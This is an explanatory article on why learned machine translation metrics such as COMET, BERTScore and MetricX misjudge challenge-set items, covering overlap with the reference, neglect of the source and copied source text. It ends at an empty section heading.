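# Why learned evaluation metrics fail on adversarial challenge sets: lexical overlap, copied source text and wrong-language outputs

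## How learned translation metrics score a text, and how a challenge set tests them

A machine translation metric is a program that scores the quality of a translation. People still trust human judgement most, but it is too slow and expensive for a developer who changes a translation system every few days, so the field relies on metrics. Most metrics compare the system's output with a reference, which is a human translation of the same text. Others, called reference-free metrics or quality estimation (QE), compare the output with the source text alone.

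Early metrics counted the words an output shares with the reference. Since about 2020, much of the research has instead used neural networks trained on human ratings, because their scores agree better with those of human raters. But some of these learned metrics give a high score to a sentence that reuses the reference's words but changes the meaning, to a source sentence that the system never translated, or to a good translation into the wrong language. Researchers look for such failures with challenge sets, which are collections of paired outputs, one sound and one flawed. A metric passes if it scores the sound output higher.

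### Why the field stopped counting words

BLEU, introduced in 2002 and for years the default metric, compares n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. It computes the fraction of the output's single words that also occur in the reference, does the same for runs of two, three and four words, and takes the geometric mean of the four fractions, with a penalty for very short outputs. chrF, introduced in 2015, counts runs of characters instead, so a word with the right stem but the wrong ending gets partial credit.

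A sentence has many good translations, but the reference is only one of them. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the reference is "people like foreign cars". BLEU gives a higher score to "people like visiting places abroad", which is about tourism, than to "consumers prefer imported cars", which means the same as the reference. BLEU also lowers the score only slightly when an output swaps two long clauses around "because", reversing cause and effect, since nearly every short run of words stays intact.

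Researchers test a metric by comparing its scores with human ratings, which come in two main forms. In direct assessment (DA), a rater gives each translation a number from 0 to 100. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), an expert marks every error and labels it by type and severity, and the penalties are added up. *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of MQM in which the penalty is 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor error, 0.1 for a minor punctuation error, and 25 for a passage too garbled to annotate.

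Most of these ratings come from WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, which has its own competition for metrics. *Unbabel's Participation in the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) compared several metrics on WMT's 2019 data. For individual sentences, it measured agreement with human raters on a scale from −1, where the metric puts every pair of translations in the wrong order, to 1, where it puts every pair in the right order. Averaged over seven language pairs with English as the target, BLEU scored 0.206, chrF 0.261, the neural metric BERTScore 0.318, and a version of COMET, a learned metric from the translation company Unbabel, 0.340. When the paper ranked whole systems and kept only the five best for each language pair, which is the comparison a developer usually cares about, BLEU averaged 0.387 and COMET 0.653.

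So the case for learned metrics is good, but it is based on averages, and no metric has very high sentence-level figures.

### BERTScore: matching tokens

BERTScore is the simplest of the neural metrics and involves no training on human ratings. It uses a pretrained language model, BERT or a similar model, to split a sentence into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each vector depends on the whole sentence, so the word "bank" gets different vectors in "river bank" and "savings bank".

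The metric then computes the cosine similarity between every token of the output and every token of the reference. This is the cosine of the angle between two vectors: 1 if they point the same way, and lower the further apart they point. Each reference token keeps only its best match in the output, and the average of those best matches is the recall, R. Each output token likewise keeps its best match in the reference, and that average is the precision, P. The final score combines the two:

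F = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the reference is "foreign cars", the output is "imported cars", and the model computes a similarity of 0.80 between "foreign" and "imported" and 0.96 between the two uses of "cars". If those are the best matches, recall and precision are both 0.88, the average of the two similarities. A metric that counts exact word matches would find one match out of two.

BERTScore's matching step can pair tokens out of order and can match two tokens to the same partner, so word order affects the score only through the token vectors. The metric compares the output only with the reference and does not use the source text. Zhang and colleagues used an English model for English, a Chinese model for Chinese and multilingual BERT for all other languages. With the multilingual model, only the reference indicates which language was requested.

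### COMET: one vector per sentence

COMET also uses the source text, so it has to compare text across languages. It does this with a multilingual encoder, a network such as XLM-RoBERTa that was trained to predict hidden tokens in text from about a hundred languages. Although the input has no language marker, sentences with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors whatever language they are in. This makes it possible to compare an English source with a German output, but it is a drawback when checking whether the output is in German.

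Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, set out the design. The same encoder processes the source, the output and the reference separately. Each of the encoder's layers produces its own vector for each token, and COMET mixes the layers with weights that it learns in training. It then averages over the tokens, a step known as pooling, so that each of the three texts becomes a single vector: s for the source, h for the output (the "hypothesis") and r for the reference. From these it builds one long list of features:

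[h; r; h⊙s; h⊙r; |h−s|; |h−r|]

Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and |h−s| is the size of the difference in each entry. A small feed-forward network, the regressor, turns the list into a score. Training adjusts both the regressor and the encoder to reduce the squared difference between the predicted score and the human one.

The source enters this list only through its product and its difference with the output. Rei and colleagues tried adding the raw vector s, but this helped in only 8 of 18 language pairs, by an average of 0.0009 in those 8. Their explanation was that the encoder aligns different languages poorly, so the reference carries most of the useful information. Leaving s out was sensible, and it means COMET relies on the reference by design.

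Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, point out that even the reference-based COMET has no explicit way to enforce the requested output language. Because the reference is in the right language, the regressor could in principle learn to penalise a mismatch, but only from examples. The training data consists mostly of valid translations in the requested language, so it contains hardly any wrong-language outputs with low human ratings from which the model could learn this penalty.

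### COMET-QE and COMETKiwi: doing without the reference

The simplest way to build a metric that needs no reference is to remove the reference from COMET's input. Rei and colleagues did this to make COMET-QE, shrinking the regressor to fit. COMET-QE still compares two separately computed vectors.

COMETKiwi, introduced by Rei, Treviso and colleagues (2022) in *CometKiwi*, joins the source and the output into one sequence and runs the encoder over both at once. The encoder's attention mechanism lets the vector for each token draw on all the others, so it can relate individual words of the output to individual words of the source. To get the score, COMETKiwi combines the encoder's layers in a learned mix, takes the resulting vector for a special first token, and passes it through a two-layer network. Training began on about 657,000 rated translations with their references included as extra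 data, and continued on source and output alone. Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling up COMETKIWI*, improved the correlation with human ratings by up to 10 points out of 100 over the 2022 model.

A metric of this kind receives no label for the requested language, and training on the same inputs cannot fix this. Given an English sentence and an accurate Catalan translation, COMETKiwi receives the same two strings whether the user asked for Catalan or Spanish, so it must return the same score. Zouhar and colleagues left COMETKiwi out of their wrong-language experiment for this reason. Rei and colleagues did put a language token before each segment for their word-level models, which mark individual words as right or wrong, because the proportion of bad words varied so much between languages. They describe no such token for the models that score whole sentences.

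### MetricX: a large language model with a number for an answer

The 2024 version of Google's MetricX, described in *MetricX-24* (Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024), fine-tunes mT5-XXL, a multilingual text model with 13 billion parameters, to produce a single score between 0 and 25. The score is modelled on an MQM penalty, so lower is better. The input is a single string containing the source after the prefix "source:", the output after "candidate:" and the reference after "reference:". As in COMETKiwi, the network can relate any word in the input to any other.

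Training has two stages because DA ratings are noisy but cover nearly 50 language pairs, while MQM ratings are careful but cover only a handful. Juraska and colleagues trained first on DA and then mainly on MQM. They found that performance on languages without MQM ratings dropped quickly in the second stage unless they kept some DA data, and that one DA rating for every four MQM ratings was enough. They also mixed examples with and without a reference and with and without a source, so that one model can work in any of these modes and can learn to discount a bad reference. The model's input does not specify which languages are involved.

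The next version of MetricX labels the source and the translation with their languages. In *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) replaced mT5 with the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's open model Gemma 3, and changed the prefixes so that an input now reads "Czech source:" and "English (United Kingdom) translation:". They were concerned that MetricX would penalise copied text too much. They wanted it to recognise when untranslated text is appropriate, and to stop mistaking a translation between two dialects for one that the system had barely translated. The labels could in principle also help with outputs in the wrong language, since the input now includes the target language.

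| Metric | Text it takes in | How it arrives at a score | Trained on human ratings? | Requested language named in the input? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | output, reference | best cosine match for each token | no | no |
| COMET | source, output, reference | separate sentence vectors, then a regressor | yes | no |
| COMET-QE | source, output | separate sentence vectors, then a regressor | yes | no |
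| COMETKiwi | source, output | joint encoding, then a regressor | yes | no |
| MetricX-24 | output with source, reference or both | fine-tuned mT5 | yes | no |
| MetricX-25 | output with source, reference or both | fine-tuned Gemma 3 | yes | yes |

### What an average leaves out

WMT's 2024 ranking puts these metrics in roughly the expected order. Freitag and colleagues report averages over six tasks of 0.589 for BLEU, 0.608 for chrF, 0.617 for BERTScore, 0.640 for COMETKiwi, 0.688 for COMET-22 (the 2022 edition of COMET) and 0.721 for the 2024 MetricX. COMET-22's higher average does not necessarily make it a better metric than chrF in every case.

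A metric's average accuracy on ordinary system outputs is a poor measure of how it handles rare errors. Suppose one pair in 200 contains an output in the wrong language, and a metric ranks all of those pairs incorrectly but 70 percent of the rest correctly. Its overall accuracy is 69.65 percent. Handling the wrong-language pairs as well as the others would raise that only to 70 percent, a change that would look like noise. The test data also resembles the training data, so errors that are rare in training are rare in testing too.

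In *Machine Translation Meta Evaluation through Translation Accuracy Challenge Sets*, Moghe, Fazla and colleagues (2024) evaluated 50 metrics separately on each error type and found that the ranking changed with the type. One of their tests covers additions, where the worse output contains a phrase with no basis in the source, such as a "selection of child-friendly options" where the German mentions only a selection. In the 2023 round, chrF scored the better output higher in about 82 percent of these pairs and COMET-22 in about 65 percent. For omissions, the figures were 89 percent for chrF and 91 percent for COMET-22. COMET-22 had the better average but was much worse than chrF at detecting invented content, a difference that a single correlation figure would not reveal.

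### ACES: the challenge set behind most of the evidence

Those tests come from ACES, the Translation Accuracy Challenge Set, which Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2022) built for WMT's 2022 competition. It has 36,476 examples in 146 language pairs and covers 68 phenomena, or kinds of error. These range from missing punctuation marks to errors that a reader can detect only with everyday knowledge, such as knowing that people open windows when the air conditioning breaks.

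The categories follow the accuracy branch of MQM, plus two more classes, for translations that contradict real-world knowledge and translations in the wrong language. Mistranslation accounts for 24,457 examples, two thirds of the total. There are 2,000 examples for wrong language, 1,300 for untranslated text, and only 100 for names and titles that a system should have left untranslated.

Most of the sentences come from three existing collections:

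- FLORES-101 and its successor FLORES-200, which contain sentences from English Wikipedia with professional translations into 101 and 200 languages;
- PAWS-X, pairs of sentences in seven languages that share most of their words, some with the same meaning and some without;
- XNLI, pairs of sentences in 15 languages in which the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

Amrhein and colleagues looked for test sets created independently of the WMT competitions, because learned metrics are trained on WMT data and a metric trained on the test sentences would have an unfair advantage.

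Every item has a source, a reference, a better output and a worse output. In one item, the source is the German "Der Manager feuerte die Bäckerin", where the ending of the last word shows that the baker is a woman. The reference is "The manager fired the baker." The better output has "the female baker" and the worse one "the male baker". The reference fits both outputs equally well, so a metric that doesn't use the source can get this right only by luck or bias. In another item, a Portuguese sentence mentions November; the better output abbreviates it to "Nov." and the worse one has "August".

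The better output in each pair only has to be better than the other one. Amrhein and colleagues often used raw machine translations that had flaws, reasoning that metrics in practice have to compare imperfect candidates. They made some items by program and others by hand, and for the automatic ones they added checks that the worse output really was worse. To test a reference-free metric, one uses the same items without the references.

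### Turning choices into a score

A metric scores both outputs of an item. If the better output gets the higher score, the pair counts as concordant. If the worse one does, or if the two scores are equal, the pair counts as discordant. Amrhein and colleagues then compute a figure modelled on Kendall's tau, a standard measure of how well two rankings agree:

τ = (concordant − discordant) / (concordant + discordant)

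If a metric ranks 60 of 100 pairs correctly, τ = (60 − 40) / 100 = 0.20. Random guessing ranks about 50 correctly, which gives a τ of about 0. A metric that always scores the worse output higher gets −1, and so does one that always gives both outputs the same score, because ties count as errors.

These values look lower than they are, and it is usually easier to think in shares. The share of pairs ranked correctly is

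(1 + τ) / 2

so 0.20 means 60 percent, 0.80 means 90 percent and −0.50 means 25 percent. The sentence-level figures from WMT's 2019 data use the same formula. BLEU's 0.206 therefore means that it agreed with the human raters on about 60 percent of pairs, and COMET's 0.340 means 67 percent. That was a real advance, but it left a third of the pairs in the wrong order, and WMT had kept only pairs on which the human ratings differed by a wide margin.

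These numbers can mislead in three ways. Many published figures average τ over several phenomena, so they convert into an average share correct in which a phenomenon with 50 items can count as much as one with 1,000. Small categories are also noisy. A fair coin gets 60 or more heads in 100 tosses about 3 percent of the time, so a τ of 0.20 on the 100 items about names and titles is only modest evidence of skill. Finally, random scoring does not give a τ of exactly zero in practice. Moghe and colleagues' random baseline scored around −0.1 in most categories, or 45 percent correct, possibly in part because of ties. A metric at −0.1 is therefore probably performing at chance, while one at −0.5 systematically scores the worse output higher.

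### The ACES-Score, and what it discounts

Ten categories are unwieldy to compare, so ACES also has a single score, the ACES-Score, which is a weighted sum of the τ values for each category. Addition, omission, mistranslation, overtranslation (a word more specific than the source) and undertranslation (a word more general than the source) have a weight of 5. Untranslated text, text that should have stayed untranslated, real-world knowledge and wrong language have a weight of 1, and punctuation has a weight of 0.1. The score can range from −29.1 to 29.1.

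The weights are the MQM penalties for major, minor and punctuation errors. Amrhein and colleagues count a translation in the wrong language as a minor error, even though it may be useless to the person who asked for it, because a language detection tool can catch untranslated and wrong-language text automatically and a human editor will spot it at once. They gave real-world knowledge the same low weight because nobody expected metrics to capture it.

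The argument is fair if a language detector runs before the metric, because the metric's failure to penalize wrong-language outputs then matters little. But the ACES-Score would describe a metric together with a detector that may not be there, and many people run a metric on its own. The reduction in weight is also large. On a scale that spans 58.2 points, a metric that drops from a perfect 1 to −1 on omissions loses 10 points, but it loses only 2 for the same drop on wrong-language outputs.

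In 2022, KG-BERTScore ranked first with an ACES-Score of 17.28. It is a reference-free metric related to BERTScore that also uses a multilingual database to match names. But its average τ on untranslated text was −0.456, so it chose the better output only about 27 percent of the time. Amrhein and colleagues advise against making strong claims about which metric is best from the ACES-Score alone, and recommend looking at each category separately.

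## Wrong translations that reuse the reference's words

Learned metrics should be harder than BLEU to fool with shared words, because they compare vectors that depend on the whole sentence. Testing this requires pairs in which the wrong translation contains nearly all of the reference's words and the correct translation contains fewer. Translation systems seldom produce such pairs, so for ACES, Amrhein and colleagues took many of them from an existing dataset for testing whether programs can recognise paraphrases.

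### How PAWS scrambles a sentence

A paraphrase classifier reads two sentences and decides whether they mean the same thing. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) found that the usual training data for this task has few pairs that share the same words but differ in meaning. Of the 400,000 question pairs in the Quora Question Pairs corpus, only about 1,000 use exactly the same words in both questions, and 80 percent of those have the same meaning. The corpus therefore gives a classifier few examples from which to learn that "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" are different trips.

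PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling) scrambles sentences with a program that first tags each word with its part of speech and marks the names of people, places and organisations. The tags form a template, which the program refills from left to right with the sentence's own words. It uses each word once and only in a slot with a matching tag, so an adjective can only replace an adjective and a place can only replace a place. A language model scores the resulting sentences for naturalness, and the program keeps the best one that differs from the original, unless its log-probability is more than 3 below the original's. For example, "Can a bad person become good?" becomes "Can a good person become bad?" Only about 3 percent of sentences yielded a usable scrambled version.

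Annotators then accepted, corrected or rejected each new sentence, and five people judged whether each pair was a paraphrase. Zhang and colleagues kept a pair for their experiments only if at least four agreed.

Swapping words in an English sentence usually changes its meaning, and 88 percent of the swapped Wikipedia pairs were not paraphrases. A classifier could do well on such data with a new shortcut, labeling any two sentences with the same words as non-paraphrases. So Zhang and colleagues added pairs made by translating English sentences into German and back, and kept those that preserved most of the words, often in a new order. One such pair is "The team also toured in Australia in 1953" and "In 1953, the team also toured in Australia." About 95 percent of the back-translated pairs were paraphrases. The whole collection has 108,463 pairs, and in its main Wikipedia part 44 percent are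 paraphrases.

### Classifiers before and after training on such pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained six classifiers on ordinary Quora pairs and tested them on PAWS pairs from the same site. They then added about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data and tested again. The table gives the accuracy of three of the six, in percent.

| Classifier | Ordinary Quora pairs | PAWS pairs, before | PAWS pairs, after |
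|---|---|---|---|
| Single words and two-word runs, without wider context | 83.2 | 29.0 | 30.0 |
| BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the sentence in order | 86.3 | 34.8 | 57.6 |
| BERT | 90.5 | 33.5 | 85.0 |

About 31 percent of the Quora pairs in PAWS are paraphrases, so BERT's 33.5 percent is close to what a program would get by answering "same meaning" every time, and below the 50 percent expected from random guessing. The extra training raised BERT to 85 percent without hurting its performance on ordinary pairs. The simplest model gained one point, since it has almost no way to represent who did what to whom.

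BERT's first result therefore reflected what it had learned, and the same architecture could do much better. The new skill carried over only partly to other text. On Wikipedia pairs, DIIN, another strong classifier, scored 46.0 out of 100 (by the area under its precision-recall curve) without any PAWS training pairs, 70.5 after training on PAWS pairs from Quora, and 92.9 with PAWS pairs from Wikipedia.

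This matters for translation metrics because BERTScore and COMET use encoders from the same family as BERT. COMET's developers trained it on human ratings of ordinary system outputs, which probably contain few scrambled near-copies of the reference.

### From paraphrases to translations

For *PAWS-X*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) had professional translators translate 4,000 of the Wikipedia pairs into French, Spanish, German, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. This gave 23,659 pairs across the six languages, excluding fragments that nobody could translate. The translators worked on each sentence without seeing the other one in its pair, and every translated pair kept the label of the English original.

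The labels are not perfect. Translators sometimes rendered a name in two ways within a pair, and the best classifier misclassified 32 of the 2,000 test pairs in all seven languages. Yang and colleagues found that most of those 32 were hard or ambiguous, and some were mislabeled or garbled. This is too little noise to explain the results on translation metrics.

Amrhein and colleagues built the test items from pairs with different meanings, using the first sentence as the reference and the second as the wrong translation. For the correct translation, they machine-translated the first sentence from another language and corrected the output by hand. They made 100 correct translations each for English, French and Japanese. The source is the first sentence in one of the other six languages, so the same contrast can recur with six different sources. BERTScore doesn't use the source, so it scores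 those six items identically, and the number of items overstates the evidence.

One item concerns a man who spoke at the International Congress of Mathematicians (ICM). In the French source and the English reference, he spoke in Toronto in 1924, Oslo in 1932 and Zurich in 1936. The wrong output starts with "He was an invited spokesman for the ICM in Toronto in 1924" but then swaps the other two cities: "in Zurich in 1932 and in Oslo in 1936". The correct output starts with "He served as a guest speaker for ICM" and then lists the three years followed by the three cities, in the right order.

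If punctuation and capitalization are ignored, the wrong output has the same 21 words as the reference, including all six uses of "in". The correct output has 18 words, of which 12 match. The six unmatched words are "served", "as", "a", "guest", "speaker" and a second "and". The gap is wider for two-word runs, where the wrong output matches 18 of 20 and the correct one 5 of 17. BLEU and any other metric that counts shared words will score the wrong output much higher.

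The congress met in Zurich in 1932 and in Oslo in 1936, so the output that ACES counts as wrong is the historically accurate one. A translation still has to follow its source, but these facts would not help a metric detect the error, even if its encoder had learned them.

### Barely better than a coin

On these items, the reference-based metrics of 2022 averaged a τ of 0.05 (± 0.12), which means they scored the correct translation higher 52.5 percent of the time. The reference-free metrics averaged 0.23 (± 0.15), or 61.5 percent. The reference-based average covers only neural metrics, because Amrhein and colleagues left BLEU, chrF and similar formulas out of the comparison.

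The neural metrics' average of 52.5 percent suggests that their sensitivity to meaning roughly offsets their bias toward the reference's words. A metric that relied only on shared words would score far below 50 percent. A reader who knows English can easily choose the correct translation, because the reference states which city goes with which year.

When Amrhein and colleagues repeated the test on the 2023 metrics, the reference-based group again averaged 0.05, and the reference-free group averaged 0.27, or 63.5 percent. Moghe and colleagues pooled both years and got 0.05 and 0.24. All three results use the same items, and several metrics were tested in both years, so the results should count as one finding that held up, not as three. Still, the reference-based average did not change after a year of new and larger models.

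Moghe and colleagues also asked general-purpose language models to grade translations from 0 to 100. The best, an OpenAI model older than GPT-4, averaged −0.031 over all mistranslation items with the reference and −0.322 without it. These results are weak evidence of how well the model understood the sentences, because it used only seven different scores on the entire challenge set and ACES counts every tie as an error. They are also weak evidence about today's far stronger models.

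### One wrong name

Scrambled sentences are an extreme case, and a more common error is a single wrong name or number in an otherwise correct sentence. In 2021, WMT's organisers tested for this by changing a number in a second human translation and checking whether metrics scored the unchanged version higher. Most neural metrics did well. Amrhein and colleagues thought this test was too easy because the two versions differed only in the number. They built a test with three levels, using true paraphrases from PAWS-X as the correct translations.

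In one example, the reference is "Michael Jackson, Prince and Madonna were, however, influences on the album". At every level, the error is that the name Garza replaces Madonna, and only the wording around it changes.

- At level 1, both outputs move "however" to the front of the sentence.
- At level 2, the correct output keeps "however" at the front, while the wrong one is the reference itself with the name changed.
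- At level 3, the wrong output stays as it was, and the correct one becomes "The record was influenced by Madonna, Prince, and Michael Jackson though".

Counting the words and two-word runs that each output shares with the reference shows how the advantage passes from the correct output to the wrong one:

| Level | Words shared: correct output | Words shared: wrong output | Two-word runs shared: correct output | Two-word runs shared: wrong output |
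|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| 2 | 11 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| 3 | 6 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Reference-based metrics got much worse from level 1 to level 3, for both names and numbers, while reference-free metrics declined far less. The error is the same at every level, so the wording must account for the difference. The 2023 metrics behaved the same way.

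ACES has other items built this way. In one, the reference gives a length of 100 feet, the correct output converts it to 30.5 metres, and the wrong output keeps the reference's number and gives 100 metres. The items on names, numbers and units belong to a group of 10,270, which also includes wrong months, nonsense words and some errors from real systems. In 2022, BLEU averaged 29 percent correct on this group, BERTScore 47 percent, the 2020 version of COMET 51 percent, COMETKiwi 75 percent and the best version of MetricX 86 percent. MetricX compares outputs with a reference, so a reference-based metric can be trained to catch many of these errors.

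### What a wrong number costs in COMET

COMET's trouble with numbers was known before ACES existed. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, found it by letting the metric choose translations. In their version of minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, a translation system generates 100 candidate translations of a sentence at random. The metric scores each candidate h against every candidate in the set, as if each of those were the reference, and the candidate with the highest average wins:

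score(h) = (1/100) Σ COMET(source, h, hⱼ)

The candidates contain many kinds of mistakes, so the ones a metric chooses show which mistakes it tolerates. In one German sentence, a musician leaves his band in 1970, but in the translation COMET chose, he leaves in 1980. Amrhein and Sennrich checked the mismatched numbers by hand for translation between German and English in both directions. They found genuine errors in 4.4 percent of numbers when BLEU chose the translations, 4.6 percent with chrF++ (a variant of chrF that also counts words), 7.2 percent with a 2020 version of COMET trained on DA ratings, and 16.6 percent with a 2021 version trained to predict MQM scores.

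They then changed one thing in a human translation and recorded how far its average 2020 COMET score against the 100 candidates fell. Changing a number lowered the score by 0.037 on average, changing a person's name by 0.068, and changing an ordinary noun by 0.232. Part of that gap comes from the design, since changing one letter tends to misspell a noun, while changing one digit produces another valid number. Replacing whole words is a fairer comparison, and the gap is just as large. In translations into English, a wrong number lowered the score by 0.064 and a wrong noun by 0.320. BLEU and chrF++ are more sensitive to changes in numbers and names than to changes in nouns.

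For comparison, the scores of two human translations of the same sentence differed by 0.111 on average. An ordinary difference in wording between two good translations can therefore change the score more than a wrong number does, as happens at level 3 of the Madonna test.

Amrhein and Sennrich repeated the measurement with two human references in place of the 100 candidates, which addresses the objection that COMET's designers never meant it to compare one machine output with another. COMET's score then fell by more in every category, by an average of 0.068 for numbers, 0.123 for names and 0.360 for nouns, but the drop for nouns was still about five times the drop for numbers. The study covers one language pair and versions of COMET that are now old, so it cannot show how widespread the weakness is.

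### Swapping one word for its synonym

The tests so far change several things at once, but Amrhein and colleagues also have one that changes a single word. They searched real machine translations for errors and, where they could, corrected each error twice, once with the reference's word and once with a synonym. One machine translation described a feathered dinosaur as having "crumbs like the Velociraptor". The reference has "claws", so one correction uses "claws" and the other "talons". A metric should score both corrections above the translation with "crumbs".

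Reference-based metrics did worse when the correct output used the synonym. Their τ fell by 0.22 on hallucinated words such as "crumbs", by 0.32 on overly literal translations and by 0.44 on single words that the system had failed to translate. Their share of correct choices therefore fell by 11, 16 and 22 percentage points. The τ of reference-free metrics rose by 0.04, 0.12 and 0.03. In 2023, the τ of reference-based metrics again fell by 0.22 to 0.44.

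The reference-based metrics score a correct word lower if it isn't the word the reference uses. The synonyms can't just be worse translations, because the reference-free metrics scored the same sentences and didn't lose points. Word order can't be the reason either, since it stays the same. The reference-based metrics do give synonyms some credit, as BERTScore is designed to do, but not enough to reliably rank them above an output with a serious error.

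### When only the source can decide

In some items, such as the one about the female baker, the reference fits both outputs equally well. In another, the German source asks what "Brühe" (soup stock) means. The reference asks what "stock" means, the correct output asks about "vegetable stock", and the wrong one asks about "penny stock". In a third kind, the French source has "depuis", which refers only to time, and the reference has "since", which can mean "from the time" or "because".

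Both outputs in such an item differ from the reference by about the same amount, so overlap doesn't favour either. The set also balances items about women with items about men, and common senses of a word with rare ones. A metric that doesn't use the source should therefore average close to 0, whatever its biases. BERTScore, for example, averaged −0.001.

Among the 2022 metrics, COMET-22 had the best reference-based average, at 0.333, or 67 percent correct, and COMETKiwi had the best reference-free average, at 0.673, or 84 percent. Much of COMET-22's result comes from a preference for "female". It was right on 97 to 100 percent of the items with a woman in the source, but on only 19 percent of those with a man in a job that people associate with women. One version of MetricX treated every "since" as temporal, so it got all the temporal items right and all the causal ones wrong. COMETKiwi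 was right on only 38 percent of the causal items.

A second measurement, by Amrhein and colleagues, supports this. They took sentences that give a reason, such as one saying the house was cooler because the apartment's air conditioner was broken. They removed the reason from the reference and tested metrics with and without it in the source. Including the reason in the source raised COMETKiwi's τ by 0.338, COMET-22's by 0.190 and BERTScore's by 0.002. No other reference-based metric gained more than 0.060.

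These values are not very stable. On the "baker" and "since" items alone, COMET-22's average fell from 0.34 in 2022 to 0.05 in 2023, and COMETKiwi's fell from 0.73 to 0.56. Moghe and colleagues warn against comparing the two years directly, because even unchanged metrics gave different results on about 7 percent of ACES items, possibly because of how the organisers handled quotation marks. COMETKiwi scored higher than COMET-22 in both years, so the gap between them is more reliable than either metric's exact score.

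In 2023 one reference-based metric made good use of the source. XCOMET-Ensemble, a combination of newer COMET models that also mark where the errors are, averaged 0.565 on the "baker" and "since" items, while MetricX-23 averaged 0.001. Amrhein and colleagues suspect that XCOMET-Ensemble learned to use the source because its developers trained the same model to work both with and without a reference.

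### Which explanation fits

Amrhein and colleagues expected trouble with the scrambled sentences because earlier work suggested that pretrained language models learn which words occur together more than they learn sentence structure. BERT's 33.5 percent on PAWS fits that account, but its 85 percent after training doesn't. Multilingual BERT, trained only on English PAWS pairs, also averaged 78.6 percent on the six other languages of PAWS-X. These encoders can represent word order well enough if their training rewards it. Insensitivity to order also cannot explain why "talons" does worse than "claws", or why the Garza error gets harder to catch as the correct output becomes less like the reference.

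Metrics fitted to human ratings may learn to treat shared words as a sign of quality, because training outputs that share many words with the reference are usually good and near-copies with a serious error are rare. The Quora data had the same problem. Some evidence supports this explanation. The largest MetricX model of 2022 averaged 0.541 on the group with names, numbers and units after training on DA ratings alone, and 0.713 when the training data included the more careful MQM ratings. In Amrhein and Sennrich's experiment, though, the COMET model trained on MQM was the worse of the two with numbers. BERTScore has the same weakness, although it was not trained on human ratings. The vectors for two uses of the same word are usually more alike than those for a word and its synonym, so comparing vectors gives higher scores to translations that reuse the reference's words, even without training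 on ratings.

Amrhein and Sennrich tested whether the rarity of such errors in the training data explains the problem. They put random errors into the numbers and names of existing training examples, lowered the ratings of those examples by a fixed penalty, and added the resulting 61,000 examples to about 640,000 ordinary ones. With the largest penalty, several kinds of errors in names and numbers lowered the score more than the same errors in nouns, but a changed digit still lowered it much less. Translations chosen by MBR with the retrained COMET kept more of the source's numbers than before, but still fewer than those chosen with BLEU. Adding more artificial data did not help further.

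So rarity is part of the problem, but probably not all of it. Amrhein and Sennrich guess that the encoder learns very similar vectors for different numbers during pretraining, and that later training can't easily separate them. They acknowledge that other ways of making the examples might work better. The retrained models' agreement with human ratings of whole systems differed from the original's by no more than 0.006 on average, so a developer who checked only that agreement would have missed both the fault and the partial repair.

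Neglecting the source is a separate fault. The clearest evidence comes from UniTE, a metric that can use the source, the reference or both. On the items with ambiguous references, it averaged 0.552 with the source alone and 0.027 with both, so adding the reference evidently stopped it from using the source as well as it could. Removing the reference doesn't always solve the problem. COMET-QE uses no reference and averaged only 0.013, while COMETKiwi, which encodes the source and output together, did far better. This comparison doesn't prove that joint encoding made the difference, because the two metrics also differ in training data and encoders.

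Source neglect alone can't explain the Toronto item either. The reference states that Oslo was in 1932, so a metric could ignore the French and still get the answer right from the English alone. Neglecting the source only removes a second way to catch the error. The synonym test shows that metrics favor translations that reuse the reference's words, and the ambiguous references show that metrics neglect the source. The scrambled sentences involve both problems, and possibly some weakness with word order, but these data can't show how much each contributes.

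Reference-free metrics cannot be misled by words shared with the reference, but they still prefer the wrong translation on nearly four in ten scrambled items. The wrong translation in the Toronto item contains every city and year in the source, so a metric that only checks whether each source word has a counterpart will not detect the error. The lead of reference-free metrics over reference-based ones also depends on the test. Moghe and colleagues note that they designed many ACES items to make the reference useless or misleading. On the ordinary system outputs of WMT 2024, where the reference usually helps, the reference-based COMET-22 was ahead of the reference-free COMETKiwi.

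## Source text copied instead of translated

Reference-free metrics can overrate outputs that share words with the source, much as reference-based metrics overrate outputs that share words with the reference. An output that copies the source matches it more closely than any translation could.

Amrhein and colleagues included source copies in ACES because weak translation systems sometimes return mostly source words, or even the entire source sentence, as they had seen in translation from Swahili to English. Stronger systems still copy source text. *RoCS-MT v2 at WMT 2025* (Bawden and Sagot, 2025) lists inappropriate copying among the errors that are more common in large language models than in dedicated translation systems.

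### Why a copy can outscore every translation

The simplest reference-free metric turns the source and the output into vectors and uses their cosine similarity as the score. Suppose an encoder turns an English source into the vector (4, 3) and a correct German translation into (3, 4). Real vectors have hundreds of entries, but two are enough to show the problem. Both vectors have length 5, so

cos(source, translation) = (4×3 + 3×4) / (5×5) = 24/25 = 0.96

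cos(source, copy) = (4×4 + 3×3) / (5×5) = 25/25 = 1

The copy scores 1 because identical texts get identical vectors, and no cosine can be higher than 1. A better encoder might raise the translation's score to 0.99, but it can never raise it above the copy's.

If the metric compares both outputs with a German reference whose vector is (5, 12), which has length 13, the translation now scores higher than the copy. The translation's similarity to the reference is 63/65, or 0.97, and the copy's is 56/65, or 0.86.

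Learned metrics can more easily avoid the error because they don't have to use similarity as the score. COMET-QE, for example, passes the differences between the two vectors to a regressor. For a copy, all these differences are zero, which rarely happens with a real translation. The regressor could learn to score such inputs low, but only if its training data contains copies that human raters marked down. Without them, it may learn only that smaller differences mean better translations.

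### Whole sentences and single words

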